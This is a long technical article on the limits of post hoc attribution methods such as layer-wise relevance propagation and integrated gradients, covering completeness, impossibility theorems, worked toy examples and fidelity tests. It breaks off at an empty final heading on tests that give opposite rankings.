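# The Limits of Post Hoc Explanation: Relevance Propagation, Integrated Gradients and Causal Claims

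## What do relevance propagation and integrated gradients compute?

Post hoc explanation means explaining how a trained machine-learning model behaves without changing the model. One common kind is attribution, which gives each input feature a score so that the scores divide the model's output, or a change in that output, among the features. If the input is a photograph, the features are pixels, and colouring each pixel by its score gives a heatmap. If the input is the state of the atmosphere, the features are quantities such as temperature and wind at the points of a grid, and the heatmap is a geographic map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

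Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients are two established methods that take a trained network and a single input and return one score per feature. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The two methods calculate their scores differently, and for some very simple networks one gives a feature all of the credit while the other gives it none.

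### The network as a function

A trained neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns an output $f(x)$. It computes this output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, and a post hoc method leaves them unchanged.

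Both methods need the output to be a single number. In a classifier, that is usually the score for one class, but the choice is harder in a forecasting model. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as their standard example of chaos. The network takes the current values of three variables and predicts their values a short time later, so a full attribution of one forecast has nine scores, one for each pair of input and output. Computing and tracking every score takes much more work in a large weather model, so researchers often first reduce the forecast to a single number, such as the average over a region. The scores then apply to that average and may hide finer structure within the region.

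### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The gradient of the output with respect to an input, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, also called the sensitivity, is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Software computes it for all the inputs in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training. Weather forecasters use a version called adjoint sensitivity, which traces the sensitivity of a forecast quantity back to the initial conditions. Higgs and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

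A gradient describes how the output changes but doesn't explain the output's value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars, where the gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same distinction with an investment example. Suppose that $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ predicts an investor's capital in ten years from the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second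 supplies 10,000. The second investment ranks higher by gradient and the first ranks higher by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

The 105,000 and the 10,000 come from multiplying each input by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. For a linear model, this product is each feature's weight times its value, which is the natural attribution. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, starts from this case. Montavon and colleagues interpret the input as the feature's presence in the data and the gradient as the model's reaction to it, so a feature scores highly if it is present and the model reacts to it.

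That product implicitly compares each feature with zero. A feature whose value is zero scores zero however sensitive the network is to it, so the method in effect treats zero as absence. That may be reasonable for a black pixel, but many scientific models first subtract the mean from every input. As Higgs and colleagues point out, zero then stands for the average state, and the scores describe departures from it. A user therefore needs to know how the modellers scaled the inputs to understand what the scores compare.

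### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit by having the user choose a baseline $x'$, the reference input with which the method compares the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks and an all-zero vector for text, but other choices can change the scores considerably.

From the baseline the method moves in a straight line to the input. A quarter of the way along, every feature has made a quarter of its total change; halfway along, half. At each point on the line the computer takes the gradient of the output with respect to every feature. It then averages those gradients, feature by feature, and multiplies each average by the distance which that feature has travelled:

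$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from baseline to input. The integral is just the average gradient along the line.

The scores add up to the quantity they explain, which here is the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

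$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to the change in the network's output between the baseline and the input. On any tiny step along the line between them, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient times its step. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in the output, and each feature's score is the total of its own terms. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the scores divide up the output itself.

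For a real network nobody works out the integral exactly. The computer takes $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and averages the gradients there:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, the user can check the approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$, then take more steps if the two differ. This check detects little besides a badly approximated integral, because countless other ways of dividing the same total would also pass it.

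The points along the line are themselves inputs to the network, and some of them may be off-manifold, meaning unlike any real data the network would receive. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which is perhaps harmless, but the midpoint between two weather maps with a cyclone in different places is a map with two weak cyclones. Higgs and colleagues warn that a long-term mean can be a state that never occurs, and that even a line between two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning. Gradients at off-manifold points count as much in the average as any others.

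### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works backward through the network's layers, from the output to the inputs, without a path or a baseline for the user to choose. It first sets the relevance of the output unit equal to the output, $f(x)$. It then divides this relevance among the units that feed the output unit, divides each of their shares among the units that feed them, and so on back to the input features. Montavon and colleagues compare the process to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out.

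The formula for dividing a unit's relevance is the propagation rule. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides it in proportion to what each input contributed when the network computed its output. Unit $j$ computed the sum

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

where $x_i$ is the value arriving from unit $i$ in the layer below, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on that connection and $b_j$ is the bias. Unit $i$ contributed $x_i w_{ij}$ to the sum, so it receives that fraction of the relevance $R_j$. Since unit $i$ usually feeds several units, its own relevance is the total of what comes back from all of them:

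$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the overall sum, its relevance has the opposite sign to $R_j$. Other rules change the fraction, for example by giving more weight to positive contributions.

The principle behind all this is conservation, which is LRP's name for completeness. The relevance in every layer should add up to the same total:

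$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

where $l$ numbers the layers and layer 1 is the input. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this kind of constraint and not by any one rule, and they are frank that conservation alone neither picks out a unique division nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample is a linear classifier whose output someone divides in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The total comes out right, but every feature gets the same sign as the output, so a feature that counted against the class shows up as evidence for it.

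LRP-0 also leaks relevance. The fractions that go to the inputs of unit $j$ add up to $1 - b_j/z_j$, because the bias is part of the sum $z_j$ but its share of the relevance isn't passed on to any input. Conservation across the inputs is therefore exact only when the biases are zero or an extra step redistributes their share to the inputs. Samek and colleagues write the equation with an "approximately equal" sign for this reason, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for computing attributions, notes that the bias absorbs relevance in every variant of LRP it presents. Sarpong and Commey state the equality for LRP without deducting the bias's share, which overstates how well LRP-0 conserves relevance.

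If bias terms are ignored, completeness and conservation serve the same purpose. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) rely on this in *LIG* to trace contributions inside the language model BERT. They compute integrated gradients for each stage within a layer, then chain the results together as LRP does, with completeness replacing conservation where the stages connect.

LRP-0 has a closer relative than integrated gradients, however. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, the basic rule gives the same scores as input times gradient. (Their version of the rule adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the proof neglects it.) The argument runs layer by layer. Suppose that the relevance of unit $j$ equals its output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, times some factor $c_j$. Putting this into the rule gives

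$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)}{z_j}\, c_j$$

The ratio in the middle is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which matches the ReLU's slope. So the factor multiplying $x_i$ follows the same recursion as the gradient, and at the input layer it is the gradient. For such networks, the backward redistribution therefore computes $x_i$ times the gradient with respect to $x_i$.

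### A worked example

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one input to show what can go wrong with gradients:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises linearly to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. For example, the output is 1 at the input $x = 2$.

The function is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and input times gradient is $2 \times 0 = 0$. A score of 0 looks odd because $x$ is the only input, and the output would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0. This is the saturation problem, in which an input has already had its full effect and a further small change to it doesn't change the output.

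With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a score of 1. This equals $f(2) - f(0)$, as completeness requires. When the average is computed with a finite number of steps, the score approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. It is 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.992 with 125.

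LRP-0 scores depend on how the network implements the function. Here the network has one hidden ReLU unit and one output unit, each with weight −1 and bias 1. At $x = 2$ the hidden unit's sum is $-2 + 1 = -1$, so the ReLU returns 0. The output unit then computes $-1 \times 0 + 1 = 1$, all of which comes from its bias. LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 1 at the output and works backward. Because the hidden unit contributed 0 to the output, it receives no relevance to pass to $x$. LRP-0 therefore gives $x$ a score of 0 and leaves all the relevance with the output unit's bias.

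LRP-0 does not avoid the flat region here, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids such regions by taking large discrete steps where the gradient takes infinitesimal ones. Ancona and colleagues' proof implies that LRP-0 could not have avoided it. LRP-0 accurately accounts for the sum at the output unit, to which the hidden unit added nothing. But the hidden unit is off because $x$ is large, and the rule cannot credit an input for switching a unit off.

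At $x = 0.5$, on the slope, the gradient is 1, and input times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-0 all give 0.5. In LRP-0 the two biases receive 1 and −1, which cancel. Whether the methods agree depends on where the input is, so comparing them on a few convenient inputs proves little.

### Three readings of a heatmap

Sundararajan and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their example, the scores are concentrated on a few pixels that appear to be lesions, with positive scores around the rim of each lesion and negative scores inside it. A doctor could take this heatmap to mean that the lesion rims account for part of the network's grade, that the grade would fall if the rims were fainter, or that lesions of this shape play some part in the disease. LRP and integrated gradients address only the first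 claim, because they compute only how the output divides among the inputs. The second claim is about how the output would change if an input changed, and the third is about causes in the world.

The two methods also divide different quantities. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the grade for this photograph and the grade for a black one, while LRP divides the grade itself, minus whatever stays with the biases. Researchers have to test separately how well either division matches the network's behaviour (its fidelity).

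What would happen if an input changed is a different calculation, and a small network shows how different. Sundararajan and colleagues use the following function for another purpose:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ the output is 1. Working through the formulas, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients, gives these figures:

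| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient, and LRP-0 | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fall in the output when that input alone goes to zero | 1 | −1 |

Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, but LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and integrated gradients gives it 1.5. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output by 1, which LRP-0 happens to match, while integrated gradients gives half that amount. To find the effect of a change, one can make the change and run the network again. For very small changes, the gradient is enough.

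The gap also appears outside toy functions. In the Lorenz-63 forecaster, Higgs and colleagues compared gradients with the scores from input times gradient and several versions of LRP across 500 states of the system. The correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.02, so the scores were practically unrelated to the gradients. Comparing only magnitudes raised the correlation to at most 0.35. Anyone who read the LRP scores as sensitivities would have been badly misled about which way a change in the initial conditions pushes the forecast.

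Attributions give even less support to causal claims about the world. Painting over the lesions in a retinal photograph might lower the network's grade, but it would not improve the patient's eyes. Similarly, if a network forecasts rain accurately from a barometer reading alone, that reading receives the entire score. Moving the needle by hand would change the forecast but not the weather. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy.

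## Why can one score per input only approximate a network's behaviour?

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that each score describes what its input does. A product of two inputs is enough to show the difference. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

at the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, with a baseline of zero. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$. Its average over the line is 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x_1$ an integrated gradients score of 3. For $x_2$ the average gradient is 1 and the distance is 3, so the score is 3 again. The two scores add up to 6, as they should.

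It is natural to conclude that each input supplies half of the output, and that removing one of them would leave the other half. But setting either input to zero removes all 6. The conclusion does hold for a different function, $g(x_1, x_2) = 1.5\,x_1 + x_2$, which has the same output and the same scores at this input:

| Quantity at (2, 3) | $f$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $g$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
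| Gradient | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| Fall in the output when that input alone goes to zero | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |

The output and the scores don't determine which function produced them. No division of the total can match the effects of both deletions in $f$, because each deletion removes 6, and two scores that add up to 6 cannot both be 6. The inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a complete method has to divide their joint effect between them. The scores alone cannot reveal an interaction, because for any scores $a$ and $b$ at this input, the additive function $\tfrac{a}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{b}{3}x_2$ receives the same scores.

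A separate score for each pair of features would record how the two interact. But an input with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs, and larger groups of features can interact as well. One score per feature is readable because it leaves out these interactions.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a far more general result than the product example about what users can learn from scores. They consider a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved within some interval around its current value.

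Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one input or many. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties if the model is smooth enough for the integral to be well defined. SHAP, a widely used method from game theory, also has both. It adds a feature to every subset of the other features and averages the resulting changes in output.

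The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the interval the user is asking about, as a black image or a training set normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, with functions that behave in the ways the user wants to tell apart inside the interval and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. For linear models, which cannot, the scores are enough to answer the user's question.

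Suppose, then, that the user wants to tell models whose output rises with the feature from models whose output falls, and adopts some rule for guessing from the scores. Let $p$ be the rule's chance of a right answer on the rising model that it handles worst, and $q$ its chance on the falling model that it handles worst. The theorem states that

$$p + q \le 1$$

for every possible rule. Tossing a coin gives one half and one half. Always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Both strategies ignore the scores and both reach the limit, which is the precise sense in which the scores are no better than random guessing. It is a statement about the worst case, and it doesn't imply that scores mislead half the time on the networks that people actually train.

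The proof constructs two models that the scores cannot separate:

1. Choose how the model should behave inside the interval, and choose any score for the feature.
2. Write a function of that feature alone that follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval and continues as a straight line outside it. Leave the slope of the outer line open.
3. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline.
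4. Part of the baseline lies outside the interval, so changing the outer slope changes that average and leaves the behaviour inside alone. Some slope gives exactly the chosen score.
5. Do this once for a rising behaviour and once for a falling one, with the same score. Any rule has to treat the two models alike, so whatever chance it has of being right about one is its chance of being wrong about the other.

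In a simple example of this construction, one feature has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first function is $x$. The second rises with a slope of 3 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the first output and lowers the second. Interaction between features, which caused the problem in the product example, cannot be the cause here because there is only one feature. The problem arises because the score reflects the total change between baseline and input, while the user asked how the function behaves near the input.

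### Which questions the theorems cover, and what still works

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attribution. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better result, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan application. In the search for spurious features, an analyst wants to know whether the output responds to something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In general, a positive score does not mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated SHAP values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't justified in general, although it doesn't show that the conclusion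 was wrong in this case.

Scores could be more accurate for trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. They started with the functions $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution. This family is too simple for the main theorem to apply. At $x = 1$, and for a range of baselines, any complete and linear score has a different sign from the slope for at least a quarter of the functions.

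They then trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps as people use them, because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, while viewers usually look at regions.

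For a sufficiently small change, the gradient always shows whether the output responds, which complete and linear methods don't guarantee even for changes this small. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on many altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many runs are enough. In their example with ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% response to a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach is practical only for narrow questions.

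Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other data that the prediction alone left open. They proved that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a function can be bent in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to have any gradient there without changing its values at any finite set of other points. For example, adding minute wiggles to a straight line can completely change its gradient at a point while barely affecting its large-scale behaviour. Gradients become informative once the user knows a limit on how fast they can change from place to place.

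These results are again about whole classes of functions, and training may well favour the smoother functions in a class. But the user has to establish separately that a given network is one of the smoother ones, since a heatmap contains no evidence of it.

Bilodeau and colleagues do not name LRP among their cases, and their conclusion only partly applies to its basic rule, LRP-0. On a ReLU network, LRP-0 reduces to input times gradient, so a user can recover the gradient by dividing each score by its input, provided the input isn't zero. The gradient is enough to answer questions about very small changes to the input. The tradeoff is that LRP-0 does not satisfy completeness.

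### Completeness against local dependence

Sarpong and Commey summarise the impossibility theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That summary better fits an earlier result in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019). The earlier result concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ within each region, with one weight per input and a single constant.

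Srinivas and Fleuret consider two requirements. The first, which they call weak dependence, is that the scores within a region depend only on that region's $w$ and $b$, so two inputs to which the network applies the same weights should get the same explanation. The plain gradient satisfies this requirement. The second, a loose form of completeness, is that the scores and the input determine the output or, with a baseline, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

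No method can satisfy both in general, because with $D$ inputs the linear function in a region has $D + 1$ parameters (the weights and the constant), while an attribution has only $D$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and since their outputs differ, the scores cannot determine the output. This argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise a single score could encode two parameters in its digits. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

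Integrated gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the consequence with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, equals $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and is zero elsewhere. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
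| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the function is $3x_1 + x_2$, so $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. But the ranking reverses because the line from the baseline first crosses a region where $x_2$ has the larger weight. That region covers most of the line to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the line to (4, 4). Someone comparing the first and last heatmaps could easily think that the network computes its output differently for those two inputs.

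Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to score the biases too. For any ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

where $b_k$ are the biases of all the units. This decomposition is exact, and its two ingredients, the input gradients and the bias terms, are constant within each region. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it assigns the whole output to the output unit's bias, just as LRP-0 does. But it has a score for every bias in the network as well as the inputs. When Srinivas and Fleuret merge them into a single heatmap, they acknowledge that the conflict returns.

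### Attributions as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain why attribution methods disagree. They treat the scores as the coefficients of a simple stand-in model, usually a linear one, fitted to the network. Fitting it involves choosing a neighbourhood (a set of altered inputs on which the stand-in should match the network) and a measure of the mismatch. They proved that eight popular methods all fit such a model and differ only in those two choices.

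For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the neighbourhood is the line from zero to the input, and the mismatch is the squared difference between gradients. For the plain gradient, the neighbourhood is a vanishingly small region around the input. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records the change in output, so its neighbourhood consists of copies of the input with one feature missing. LRP does not belong to the family, because it can give different relevance scores to two networks that compute the same function.

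In the product example, the function $g$ is such a stand-in. Han and colleagues suggest a small correction to integrated gradients that leaves out the final multiplication by the input, so that the coefficients apply to the original features. At $(2, 3)$ the corrected method gives slopes of 1.5 and 1, which are the slopes of $g$. Therefore $g$ matches the product's gradients along that line better than any other linear function does. The match is rough even there, since halfway along, at $(1, 1.5)$, the product is 1.5 and $g$ is 3.

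The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues generalises this. However well a stand-in fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any stand-in of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds the input where the stand-in does worst and takes the line from the original input to that one as the new neighbourhood. If the network is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the bound is trivial. Otherwise the theorem guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly on inputs that no user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their result is more damaging in this respect, because the failures occur around the input that the user wants explained.

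If attribution methods approximate a network over different neighbourhoods, they can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Han and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the test. For a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, integrated gradients and occlusion identified unimportant features best when the test replaced those features with zero, but the plain gradient did best when the test added small random changes. Choosing a numerical test of fidelity therefore also involves choosing a neighbourhood.

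### Must an imperfect explanation be wrong?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using post hoc explanations, which can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther and colleagues). *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the dilemma behind this objection. An explanation that reproduced a complex network perfectly would be as hard to understand as the network. An explanation simple enough to understand must therefore differ from the network somewhere, and it is wrong wherever it differs. On this view, people should instead use models they can understand directly.

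Rudin's objection needs one refinement when applied to attributions. The scores of 3 and 3 for the product are correct values of a well-defined quantity. The error arises when someone uses them to predict what the network would do on another input, for example that deleting $x_1$ would leave an output of 3. The objection still holds, because people mostly want explanations in order to make such predictions.

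Oh accepts that post hoc explanations are approximate but denies that this disqualifies them. Scientists learn from models that contain deliberate falsehoods. Even a model that people can understand directly simplifies the world, so anyone who accepts that imperfect match should be willing to accept an explanation that matches a network imperfectly. But Oh requires "awareness of departure", meaning that users have to know where and how the explanation diverges from the truth.

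Many idealisations in physics meet this condition. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes very small swings, so for a swing of 20 degrees to either side it gives a period about 0.8% too short. The false assumption is harmless because a physicist can calculate the size of the error, and knows that the formula always underestimates the period and that the error shrinks as the swing gets smaller.

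A heatmap alone gives no such figure for its error. The product $f$ has the same scores as $g$, but reading those scores as the effects of deletion gives an error of half the output for $f$ and none for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction makes any behaviour near the input compatible with any score, so the scores alone put no limit on the error. Oh concedes that the paper does not turn its bounds into measurable criteria and leaves open what would count as sufficient. Without such criteria, the analogy with scientific idealisation fails, because we cannot tell whether a heatmap is accurate enough.

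Heatmaps can be a useful source of hypotheses when researchers test those hypotheses by other means, though this is a more modest role than explaining the network. Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in which heatmaps highlighted fat cells near the insulin-producing islets. The researchers then measured the distances and found, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass, that the islets were closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. The measurements support that finding whether or not the heatmaps described the network well.

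Another option is to state the permitted error in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance, and only if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Their company, Guide Labs, builds language models to meet such conditions, so it stands to gain if post hoc methods look worse by comparison. But it is hard to dispute their observation that a user who receives an ordinary finished network may be unable to tell how close to linear it is around a given input, and so how far to trust a gradient.

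## How is the fidelity of an explanation measured, and how high is it?

A tolerance for error is useful only if someone can measure the error. This was easy for the product of two inputs, because anyone can compare the scores with the formula. A trained network has no readable formula, so researchers usually use the scores to predict how the output will respond to some change. They then make the change, run the network again and compare the result with the prediction. The measured fidelity therefore depends on which change they make and what they take the scores to predict.

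### Tests that change the input

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the features by score and replaces the highest-ranked one with a neutral value, such as grey for a pixel. The next highest follows, and so on, with a new run of the network after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. A common summary is the average fall over the first $K$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s(x)-s\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big)\Big]$$

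Here $s(x)$ is the output to be explained, $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features, and $x^{\setminus S_k}$ is the input without them. An insertion test does the reverse. The researcher starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels with the highest score first, and averages the output over the steps. If the explanation is faithful, the output should recover quickly.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two related measures in 2020 for explanations that select a set $R$ of words from a text:

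$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s\big(x^{\setminus R}\big), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s\big(x^{R}\big)$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected words. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because deleting those words should lower the output a lot. Somewhat confusingly, it has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should lower the output very little.

These measures use the scores only to rank or select features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses their sizes. The researcher draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual fall in the output with the fall that the scores $\phi$ predict:

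$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, work out what a researcher who uses each test takes the explanation to claim:

| Test | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Removing features in order of score lowers the output quickly |
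| Insertion curve | Restoring features in order of score recovers the output quickly |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on the selected features |
| Sufficiency | The selected features are enough to support the output |
| Infidelity | The scores predict how much each perturbation changes the output |

An explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose that an explanation of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ selects $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible value. Keeping $x_1$ and setting $x_2$ to zero also lowers the output to 0, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible value. For the function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, which is 1 when either input is 1, the same selection has the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency.

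Minimizing infidelity can even conflict with completeness. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each input of the product a score of 0.5. If the perturbations delete one input at a time, those scores have an infidelity of 0.25. Scores of 1 and 1 have an infidelity of zero, but they violate completeness because they add up to twice the output.

### Unrealistic inputs, and retraining

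To delete a feature, the researcher has to replace it with something else, and the result is usually off-manifold, meaning unlike the training data. A photograph with thousands of scattered grey pixels is one example. The output may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the image is unfamiliar, and the researcher can't tell which from the size of the fall.

For example, suppose that two inputs are always equal in real data and that a network computes

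$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

On real data the second term is always zero, so the network returns $x_1$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, but replacing $x_2$ with zero raises it to 11. A researcher would conclude from this that $x_2$ matters a great deal, even though the input $(1, 0)$ never occurs in real data.

Weather variables such as wind, pressure and temperature constrain one another. Higgs and colleagues note that researchers generally can't perturb these inputs one at a time without breaking physical consistency. They suggest instead altering "super-features", which are physically coherent groups such as coupled fields or connected regions.

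Another remedy is to retrain the network. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the researcher removes the highest-scored fraction $t$ of the features from every training and test example. A new network $f_t$ then learns from the altered data, and the result is the loss of accuracy:

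$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(f_t)$$

The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so the patches no longer put its inputs outside the training distribution, but it is a different network from the one being explained. Suppose that two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation attributes the output entirely to that feature. When the researcher removes it and retrains, the new network learns to use the second feature instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct explanation scores badly. ROAR therefore tests whether the high-scored features carry information that the remaining ones lack, which depends on the data as much as on the network.

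### Tests that give opposite rankings

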